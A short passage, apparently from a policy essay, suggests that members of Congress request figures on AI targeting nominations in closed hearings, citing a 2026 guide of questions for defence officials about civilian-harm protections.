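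Congress could ask for the figures in a closed hearing without a new law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. A member with the four-choice log in mind could ask for the highest rate among the last thousand nominations and the name of the person who accepted it.
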